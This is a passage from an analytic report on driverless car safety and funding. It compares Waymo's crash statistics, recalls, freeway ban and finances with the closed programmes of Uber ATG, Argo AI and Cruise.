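Another shortcut is to count something more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a post to a system safety mailing list, suggested counting crashes, which would take about a million miles. He reasoned that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which will keep most crashes from becoming fatal.

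His argument assumes that software has the same mixture of mild and deadly crashes as people do. Americans had one death for roughly every 170 reported crashes in 2013, but the ratio for software could be different. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. That mixture differs from the human one and is probably less deadly. A company could also have software that almost never has minor crashes but very occasionally drives at full speed into something it failed to recognise.

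Minor crashes are the most common, but also the hardest to compare with human driving. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, about three times the 2013 human rate for reported crashes. But California's count includes any contact, however slight, while NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 60% of crashes that only damage property. Injuries are probably the best compromise, because they are frequent enough to count within a few million miles and serious enough that most of them reach the police. Waymo's published comparisons, which favour its cars, mainly use injuries and airbag deployments.

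### Failures that crash rates miss

Some critics accept these comparisons but think they leave out what matters. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that a generic count of miles can't show whether a car "knows how to drive safely". Analysts in Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's record comes only from urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

The school buses are a good example of the critics' point. A car that passes a stopped bus while no child is crossing causes no crash, so it adds nothing to any of the rates above, and it could do so hundreds of times before anyone is hurt. Crashes between other vehicles are missing too. When a Waymo stopped in a lane of a San Francisco freeway in October 2025 and two vehicles collided while passing it, the crash fell outside Waymo's method of comparison because neither of them touched the Waymo. (The human figures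 have the same gap, since police reports don't list vehicles that nobody hit.)

Even when a crash is counted in the statistics, it can remain unclear whether the car was driving safely. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, and that a human driver would probably have hit the child at about 14 mph. According to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child*, NHTSA is looking at whether the car showed the caution expected near a school. Waymo's comparison starts from the moment the child appeared. The regulator also wants to know whether 17 mph was too fast for passing a double-parked SUV, which could be true even if the car reacted better than any human would have.

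The averages measure what matters most to the public, how many people get hurt, and it would be a mistake to dismiss a large reduction in injuries because the remaining failures look strange. But the averages are less reliable for predicting future injuries. The RAND formula assumes that each mile is independent of the others and that future miles resemble past ones. A fleet that moves into snow or onto freeways breaks the second assumption. A software update can break the first, because every car may get the same new fault on the same day, which doesn't happen to human drivers. A company can limit the damage by updating a few cars first and waiting before updating the rest, but rare faults can take millions of miles to appear, and a few cars need a long time to drive that far.

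## Waymo: nearly twelve years to a driverless service

Waymo leads the American robotaxi business by a wide margin, and its record is long enough to compare its spending with its progress over time. Google began the project in January 2009 with engineers from the Stanford University team that had entered driverless cars in two races the Pentagon's research agency ran in 2005 and 2007. By the end of 2015 Google had spent $1.1 billion, and its cars had driven more than a million miles. That autumn a blind man rode alone through Austin in a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. A public service took another five years, though anyone who saw the ride could have expected one within a year or two.

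### Money and milestones

| Date | Step | Money at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2015 | First ride alone by someone from outside Google | Google's own; no funding round yet |
| October 2017 | Tests with no safety driver in Chandler, near Phoenix | Alphabet's own; no funding round yet |
| December 2018 | Ride service opens near Phoenix, still using safety drivers | Alphabet's own; no funding round yet |
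| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public near Phoenix | Seven months after the first round; $3 billion raised so far |
| June 2024 | San Francisco opens to everyone | Three years after a $2.5 billion round |
| November 2024 | Los Angeles opens to everyone | Weeks after a $5.6 billion round took the total past $11 billion |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 paid rides a week in six metropolitan areas | Reported as Waymo announced a $16 billion round at a $126 billion valuation |
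| October 2026 | Service in 15 metropolitan areas | Eight months after that round; first loan, of $5 billion |

Waymo took its hardest step in 2017, when it first sent cars out with nobody at the wheel. It did this before any funding round, using only Alphabet's money. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix after a round, but by then it had been testing empty cars in the same suburbs for three years, so the new money can't have paid for the basic ability to drive.

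After opening to everyone in Phoenix, Waymo took three years and eight months to do the same in a second city, although it raised $2.5 billion in that time. It reached 13 more metropolitan areas in the next 28 months. This is roughly what one would expect if the early openings depended mostly on finding and fixing faults, and the later ones mostly on adding cars, depots and staff.

The dates of the rounds are weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons. Investors pay more for a system that already works, so the big rounds were partly a result of the milestones. And much of the money came from the parent company. Bloomberg reported that Alphabet supplied $13 billion of the $16 billion in 2026, and Alphabet also led the 2024 round. It could have given Waymo that money earlier if it had thought more money would help. (The loan is different. According to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los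 robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), the investment firms PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street were the main lenders.)

Google's first $1.1 billion and the funding rounds add up to about $28 billion, excluding the loan. This total leaves out Alphabet's spending between 2016 and 2019 and includes some money Waymo has not yet spent.

### How the car drives

Each car carries lidar, radar and cameras. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to map objects up to 300 metres away in three dimensions. Radar works similarly with radio waves, and Waymo uses it to track moving objects and see around other vehicles. Cameras detect the colour and text that the software needs to read traffic lights and signs. The sensors fail in different conditions, so one can often compensate for another. Google's early cars used a lidar unit that cost $75,000, and Waymo cut the price by about 90% in 2017 by building its own.

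The software compares what the sensors detect with a detailed map that Waymo makes before it starts service in a city. Because the map already shows the layout of the road, the software mainly has to deal with whatever is moving or has changed. It predicts what each nearby road user will do next, using neural networks trained on recorded driving, and then chooses a path. Construction zones are difficult for this design because the road no longer matches the map.

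In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote assistance staff helped its California cars 161,824 times, according to Hubbard, who analyses the company's filings with the state. That is 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. If the rate stays flat, Waymo will need more remote staff as its cars drive more miles, with or without passengers.

The helpers also make mistakes. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a request for remote help. The worker wrongly indicated that the bus's signals were off, and the car drove past while the stop arm was still out, according to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

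### Entering a city

Waymo usually opens with a service area of 20 to 60 square miles and a waiting list, then expands the area in steps and adds airports and freeways separately. In late October 2026, it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five existing service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Getting regulatory approval can take longer than preparing a service. California requires approval from two agencies, one after the other. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating domain, including San Diego and Sacramento, on November 21, 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. Waymo then needed the California Public Utilities Commission to approve a new passenger safety plan, which it did on August 14, 2026, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and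 0004-A* (2026). Waymo had promised San Diego its first riders in mid-2026 and began admitting the public there at the start of September. More money could not have removed the nine months between the two approvals, though Waymo may have used some of that time to prepare.

Other places have not given permission. Waymo's permits to test in New York City expired in March 2026, after the state's governor dropped a proposal to allow robotaxis elsewhere in the state. Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, and four of Waymo's 15 areas are there. Kara Kockelman, a civil engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) that permissive rules brought the companies to Austin, and that mild weather may have played a part in the move to San Antonio.

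Published counts of those areas differ, partly because Waymo was expanding quickly. It served five cities in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, and six metropolitan areas in February 2026. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) put the total at 14 by September 2, and it was 15 by late October. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) gave 13 on November 17, but Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gave 15 a day later. The lower count probably leaves out Denver and Las Vegas, which still had waiting lists.

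In October 2026, Waymo's service covered about 1,890 square miles, where 11.3 million people live. That is about 3% of the American population, and nearly seven times as many people as the service covered in February 2024.

### Ridership, and a slower 2026

Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The weekly count had passed 400,000 by February 2026 and reached 500,000 in March, a tenfold rise in 22 months.

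Since then the published figure has barely moved. In October, Alphabet again reported more than 500,000 and gave a target of 1 million by the end of the year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. If rides had kept doubling every six or seven months, Waymo would have been close to 1 million by then. In mid-November Waymo was still quoting "over half a million".

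Waymo also appears to have too few cars to reach the target. At February's rate of rides per car, 1 million rides a week would require about 7,500 cars. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November. The fleet has grown by about half since February, while weekly rides have grown by perhaps a quarter.

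The California filings give more detail than the company's round numbers:

| California, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | About 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | About 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Average ride | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles |
| Remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Collisions, including minor contact | 291 | 201 |

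So for every ride of 4.25 miles, a car drove almost another 4 miles with nobody in it. Hubbard suggests three possible reasons: Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, sent cars to prepare new areas, or distributed its fleet poorly while it had only partial access to freeways. The filings don't show which of these apply. The first would matter most for this report, because it would mean Waymo was spending money on cars it could not yet fill.

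The quarterly figure also obscures a recovery in September. Rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. The dip coincided with a pause in freeway service, which returned gradually from the end of July. But September's figure was only 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April.

California accounted for around 70% of Waymo's rides in September, if the national total was close to 500,000 a week. The dozen areas outside the state therefore shared about 150,000 weekly rides. Many of them had opened within the past year, so that number may rise, but opening in a new city evidently adds few rides at first.

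### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, published in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The human baseline comes from police crash records for the same areas, adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 85% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death.

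Waymo also worked with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, on a 2024 study of insurance claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving. The researchers estimated that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had 26 injury claims and 78 property damage claims. Waymo had two possible injury claims and nine property damage claims.

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of claims and hardly at all on the share of national driving, so some experts made a poor objection when they said that 25 million miles is only 0.0008% of the 3 trillion that Americans drive each year. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of two or fewer injury claims when 26 are expected would be about one in 500 million. It is more reasonable to question whether 26 is the right number and whether to trust a company's study of its own product.

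In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers and independent of Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Arizona, California and Texas between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes overall, 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes and 81% fewer crashes that hurt or killed someone. In crashes serious enough to report to the police, the Waymo was at fault 8% of the time, and fault was unclear in another 8%.

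The comparison favours Waymo partly because its cars sometimes travel empty, while a human-driven car always has someone inside who could be hurt. This affects the injury figure more than the total crash figure, which may be why the reduction is smaller for all crashes. Waymo can also stop its service in a storm, while the human baseline includes people who drove through it.

Third, the rates are per mile and include empty miles, which private cars don't drive. If about half of Waymo's miles carry a rider, 81% fewer injury crashes per mile becomes about 60% fewer per mile of passenger travel. That is still a large reduction, and a fairer comparison with human taxis, which also drive empty, would give a figure between the two. The biases would have to be much larger than these for Waymo's cars to be more dangerous than human drivers on the streets in the study.

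The evidence on deaths is thinner. Fraga (2026) reports in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that Waymo passed 300 million driverless miles by late October. Its cars have been in at least two fatal collisions, both set off by other drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so the numbers are too small to show whether Waymo's cars are more or less deadly.

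More cars also mean more crashes in total. In Los Angeles, crashes involving Waymos tripled in a year while the crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Residents who see more crashes in the news can easily conclude that the software is getting worse.

These studies provide little evidence about freeways. The institute's data contain no interstate driving, and Waymo offered its first public freeway rides in November 2025, after all three study periods had ended.

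### Five recalls in a year

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA and issue a recall. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall normally means a software update, not a visit to a garage. It had recalled its software at least three times by mid-2025, and did so five more times in the twelve months to November 2026.

| Filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | Waymo's response |
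|---|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | 3,067 | New software in November 2025 |
| May 6, 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Same-day limits on where and when cars drive; a full fix by October, Waymo says |
| July 2, 2026 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software in June 2026 |
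| November 19, 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway limits; fix unfinished |
| November 19, 2026 | Stopped for a police officer's hand signal, then drove on after losing sight of the officer | 4,488 | New software by November 6 |

The school bus fault shows how an improvement can cause a failure by interacting with an older rule, even when neither is dangerous alone. Waymo's software had long included a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions made the software treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the old rule then made the car move. Waymo recorded the first case on September 22, found the cause in October and finished updating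 the fleet on November 17, eight weeks after the first case. Police had issued 12 citations by then, and no car had hit anyone.

But in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of happened after Waymo had installed it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Human drivers often pass school buses illegally too. In a 2026 survey, about 101,000 American school bus drivers reported 56,024 illegal passes in a single day. This helps put Waymo's violations in proportion, but it does not explain why the fault kept recurring after Waymo had diagnosed it.

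In several of these cases the sensors had worked. The cars in the school bus cases had stopped for the bus. The empty car that floodwater swept off a San Antonio road in April had detected the water, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and drove on at reduced speed. The hand-signal recall followed a crash in May in which a Waymo stopped for an officer, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and pulled out into another vehicle. Better lidar would not have helped in any of these cases, because the software had the relevant information but gave it too little weight or failed to retain it.

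Waymo first responded to the flooding by restricting where and when its cars could drive. On the day of the incident, it changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from high-speed roads that might flood. Such restrictions are quick to make and probably safe, but they reduce the service. In May, Waymo paused rides in parts of Texas and Georgia because cars were still entering flooded streets.

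### Off the freeways

On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven more Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard. Waymo stopped freeway rides, updated every car by June 29, and resumed the rides over the summer. In September it extended them to Austin.

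Between October 1 and November 6, eight Waymos entered closed freeway lanes, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the recall filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Three of them were probably the cars that drove into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and a video spread widely. Waymo narrowed its freeway operations the same day. On November 9, three more cars drove into a coned-off work zone.

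On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on all the state's freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. It gave no date for their return but continues to test on freeways with people behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. On November 20 it was still working on the fix. The order does not affect city streets, and in early December Waymo opened its service to teenagers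 in six more cities.

This is a capability delay in the sense used earlier, and it came nine months after the largest funding round in Waymo's history. People work on foot in the closed-lane zones, and by Waymo's own count its cars entered the zones at speed 24 times in seven months. Nobody has reported a collision or injury from these incidents, so one could argue that the regulator is overreacting, but cars that keep doing this may eventually hit someone. Waymo's funding let it keep a large fleet and staff while it worked on the problem, but the company still could not know in June that the fix would fail in October.

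### Profit per ride

Nobody outside Alphabet knows whether Waymo makes money on a ride, because Alphabet reports Waymo's results within its Other Bets division, which also includes an internet access business and several smaller ventures. In the third quarter of 2026, the division had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion. Hong (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the division lost about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. Even if all the revenue were Waymo's, the $126 billion valuation would be about 85 times the company's yearly sales.

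A year earlier, the division had revenue of $343 million and a loss of $1.43 billion, according to Infobae, so revenue grew by $29 million while the loss grew by $620 million. Over the same year, Waymo's quarterly rides in California rose by about 1.4 million. If nothing else in the division had changed, the new revenue would be about $20 per extra ride, and less after counting rides in other states. But the division's other businesses may have shrunk, in which case Waymo's fares brought in more.

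Outsiders can estimate some of the costs of a ride. On the assumptions used earlier, the car itself costs between $2 and $4 per ride. With 70 remote assistants on duty around the clock and 400,000 rides a week, each ride uses less than two minutes of an assistant's time, which costs under a dollar at $30 an hour. Cleaning, charging, parking, repairs and insurance are the large unknowns, and miles driven without passengers add to several of these costs.

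The division's loss doesn't show whether Waymo makes money on its rides, because it includes research and the cost of preparing cities that have no riders yet. Waymo could be earning a few dollars on each ride in San Francisco and still lose billions, or it could be losing money on every ride everywhere. The $5 billion loan is weak evidence for the first possibility, since lenders gain nothing from a high valuation and want only repayment with interest, though they may be counting on the resale value of the cars or on Alphabet for that.

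## Uber ATG, Argo AI and Cruise: three funded programmes that closed

Alphabet has kept covering Waymo's losses, but the owners of three other large American programmes stopped funding theirs. Uber sold its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), in December 2020. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in October 2022, and General Motors (GM) stopped funding robotaxis at its Cruise unit in December 2024. All three programmes had received billions of dollars, but they made very different amounts of progress.

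| | Uber ATG | Argo AI | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | 2015 | 2016 | 2013; GM bought it in 2016 |
| Money | $2.5 billion to $3 billion spent | $3.6 billion committed, $1.6 billion of it in staff and technology | More than $10 billion |
| Furthest point reached | Supervised driving with frequent problems | Driverless tests carrying employees in two cities | Driverless paid rides for the public |
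| End | Sold to Aurora for shares | Closed; Ford and Volkswagen hired some of the staff | Merged into GM's driver-assistance work |

### Uber ATG

Uber started ATG in Pittsburgh by hiring about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre. In August 2016 it bought Otto, a self-driving truck company less than a year old, for shares worth a reported $680 million. Otto's co-founder Anthony Levandowski had been a leading engineer on Google's cars, and Uber put him in charge of its self-driving programme.

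Six months later Waymo sued, alleging that Uber had stolen its technology (Fortune, 2018). Waymo said Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before he left, including lidar designs. Uber fired him in May 2017. In February 2018, a few days into the trial, Uber settled by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promising to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its cars. Uber's chief executive said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached the company. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret.

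Uber bought Otto to skip years of work by hiring people who had already done it, and there is little sign that this worked. According to internal documents described by Morris (2017), Uber's safety drivers took over once every 0.8 miles in early March 2017, slightly more often than in January. Most of these takeovers were for minor problems. Fleet Management Weekly, using the same documents, reports that the cars averaged 196 miles between interventions that prevented an accident, up from 125 miles at the start of February. Waymo reported to California that its drivers took over about once every 5,000 miles in 2016, though the state's count leaves out many minor takeovers.

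### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object about 350 feet ahead and labelled it a vehicle |
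| 5.2 | Relabelled it an unknown object and assumed it was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Labelled it a bicycle, at first standing still and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Labelled it unknown again, now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Labelled it a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency, and held off braking for one second |
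| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently |

The Uber car's sensors detected the woman in plenty of time as she walked steadily across the road. But the software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions and discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

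The one-second wait was also deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies. From the braking limits Uber set, I estimate that the car needed about 140 feet to stop from 45 mph, which it would cover at that speed in just over two seconds. It could have stopped if the software had recognised the danger when it first labelled her a bicycle.

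Uber's modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking would have avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The driver could have prevented the crash too. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", including its weak supervision of drivers. ATG had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division. It rarely checked the video from inside the cars, although between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy.

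Uber had two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that this let it run more cars. The change gave Uber more miles from the same staff, but it removed a person who might have noticed that the driver was watching her phone. Uber learned little from the extra miles. Its cars had already driven the 11-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles. Drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, but the software still made no proper allowance for them.

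### From Uber to Aurora

A year after the crash, investors put another $1 billion into ATG. According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020), Toyota and the parts maker Denso supplied $667 million and SoftBank $333 million, at a valuation of $7.25 billion.

Uber's self-driving cars did not improve in line with the money spent on them. In 2020 a manager in the self-driving unit warned Uber's chief executive by email that the unit had failed to make meaningful progress. The Information's *Infighting, 'Busywork,' Missed Warnings* reports that after five years and about $2.5 billion, the car could not go more than half a mile without a problem. According to Gizmodo, Uber also failed to automate a one-mile run between its two Pittsburgh offices. Software leaders said they dropped that project because it would not help on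 other routes. That is a fair reason in principle, but a team close to driverless service should have found the route easy.

Uber sold ATG to Aurora, a start-up led by Chris Urmson, who had earlier run Google's self-driving project. DW gives the price as $4 billion, but Aurora paid in shares and Uber invested $400 million in Aurora. Chapman and Hull (2020) report in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* that Uber received 26% of Aurora, or 40% including the stakes of ATG's staff and investors. That 40% was worth $4 billion at the deal's $10 billion valuation of Aurora, and subtracting Uber's cash leaves $3.6 billion for ATG, half its 2019 valuation. Even that depends on the generous $10 billion figure for Aurora, which investors had valued at $2.5 billion in 2019, according to Crowe (2020) in *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era*.

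Aurora said it would use ATG's people and technology on heavy trucks first. It launched driverless freight runs in Texas in the spring of 2025, and its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) claims more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026. Soon after the launch, the truck maker Paccar asked for a person in the driver's seat. Aurora promises in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that a new fleet will run without this "partner-requested observer". Aurora says the observers do not drive, but a truck carrying someone who could take over is not driverless in the way a Waymo is.

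Aurora had five trucks running in October 2025 and planned to have hundreds by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). A year later it had built just over 20 new driverless trucks and expected to have 200 in operation by the end of December, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. It planned to start building 20 trucks a week in early December, which would add about 80 by the new year. The target looks optimistic, because the other 100 would have to come from November's production and the existing fleet. Aurora lost $234 million on revenue of $3 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026).

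Federal rules had also posed a small legal obstacle to driverless trucks. They require a driver who stops on a highway shoulder to place warning triangles around the truck, which is impossible when no one is in the cab. In October 2026 the regulator allowed warning beacons on the cab instead, over the objections of truck safety groups and an association of owner-operators.

### Argo AI

Ford committed $1 billion to Argo in 2017, when the company was a few months old. Its founders were Bryan Salesky, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, and Peter Rander, who had worked at Uber ATG. In 2019 Volkswagen agreed to invest $2.6 billion, made up of $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving subsidiary, which the companies valued at $1.6 billion. From 2020 the two carmakers held equal stakes.

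In May 2022 Argo began carrying its own employees in driverless cars in Miami and Austin. Members of the public who hailed its cars through Lyft still rode with safety drivers. Five months later Ford decided to wind the company down, and according to Fortune (2022), Volkswagen then withdrew too.

AP (2022) reports that Ford stopped funding Argo AI because its executives saw no path to a profit and wanted to work on driver assistance instead. Ford did not blame a crash or a regulator. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and that "we won’t necessarily have to create that technology ourselves." Ford (2022) told analysts that the industry had invested an estimated $100 billion in Level 4 without anyone finding a profitable business model at scale. If that is McKinsey's total, most of it did not go to Level 4. Farley's forecast has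 held up so far, since even Waymo has not shown that its rides make money.

Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo, but much of that reversed a paper gain of about $3.5 billion that it had booked in 2020, when Volkswagen's investment raised the value of Ford's stake. The write-off is therefore a poor measure of how much Ford spent on engineering.

Ford hired about 550 of Argo's roughly 2,000 people into a new subsidiary, Latitude AI, which works on driver assistance. Salesky and Rander founded Stack AV, a self-driving truck company. Volkswagen took roughly the approach Farley had described, turning to a supplier, Mobileye, for the system in its robotaxi vans.

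Argo is the hardest of the three to call a technical failure. It had reached driverless testing faster than Waymo did, and its owners closed it before it was clear how much further it had to go. Ford's decision is reasonable if a carmaker can buy a working system cheaply later, but a mistake if the first company to build one keeps the technology to itself.

### Cruise

GM bought Cruise in 2016 in a deal that press reports valued at up to $1 billion. *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024) reports that more than $10 billion had gone into the company by the end of 2024. Some of it came from outside investors such as Honda.

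Cruise got much further than Uber or Argo. It opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in early 2022 and, according to CarExpert, started commercial service there that June. In August 2023 California let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

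On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The human driver fled. Cruise says its car could not have avoided the collision. The car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

After a failure, a Level 4 car is usually programmed to move out of traffic before it stops. In the Cruise crash, this rule caused further harm because the software had not detected the person under the car. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look.

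California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The DMV said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging and had shown officials only part of the video, according to Luu's summary of an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video.

The law firm's account makes both versions partly believable. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise meant to play the whole video in its meetings with regulators, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because the company preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) adds that some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who were to brief officials. Cruise also gave journalists an incomplete account,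 because its leaders were intent on showing that a human driver had hit the woman first.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise was paying, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Smart Cities Dive reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal inquiry, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

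The lost time hurt Cruise far more than the fine. The company paused driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. It returned to supervised testing in 2024 but never again carried passengers without a driver.

GM ended its robotaxi funding on December 10, 2024, fourteen months after the crash. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to scale up and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. On a call with analysts, chief executive Mary Barra stressed the importance of driver assistance, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*. GM merged Cruise's engineers with the team behind Super Cruise, its hands-free driving feature, and laid off about half the remaining staff early in 2025. That October it announced a car for 2028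 that would let the driver look away from the road, which it is building with Cruise's technology.

### Why Waymo survived

Waymo began as a Google project four years before Cruise, six before Uber ATG and nearly eight before Argo. But it took longer to start regular tests with nobody at the wheel, at more than eight years compared with about seven for Cruise and five and a half for Argo. The later companies could hire people trained at Google and use better sensors and machine learning. Waymo's early start mattered because investors and parent companies lost patience at about the same time. When Ford gave up in 2022, Argo was six years old and had no driverless service. Waymo had none at that age either, but nobody was then comparing it with a competitor that had one.

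Alphabet could also bear its losses more easily than GM could. In 2023 Cruise lost about $2.7 billion, equal to more than a quarter of GM's net profit of $10.1 billion. Alphabet's Other Bets division lost $4.1 billion that year, less than 6% of Alphabet's net profit of $73.8 billion. Still, GM could have afforded to keep funding Cruise and chose not to. Five weeks after California suspended Cruise, GM announced a $10 billion share buyback, about as much as Cruise had cost in total.

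I think the best-supported explanation for the closures of Argo and Cruise is that their owners were no longer willing to fund them. But this explains less than it seems to, because a programme that closes has, almost by definition, lost its funding. It is more useful to ask why the owners stopped. GM stopped funding Cruise partly because Waymo was already ahead.

Waymo reported faster growth in driverless miles than Cruise in 2023, which does not fit the popular explanation that Waymo fared better because it expanded more slowly. Both companies announced their first million driverless miles that February, and by October Cruise claimed about 5 million and Waymo about 7 million. Waymo did drive in fewer cities, while Cruise was testing or preparing to launch in more than a dozen. That could have stretched Cruise's managers, but it had no obvious connection to a crash in San Francisco, the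 city Cruise knew best.

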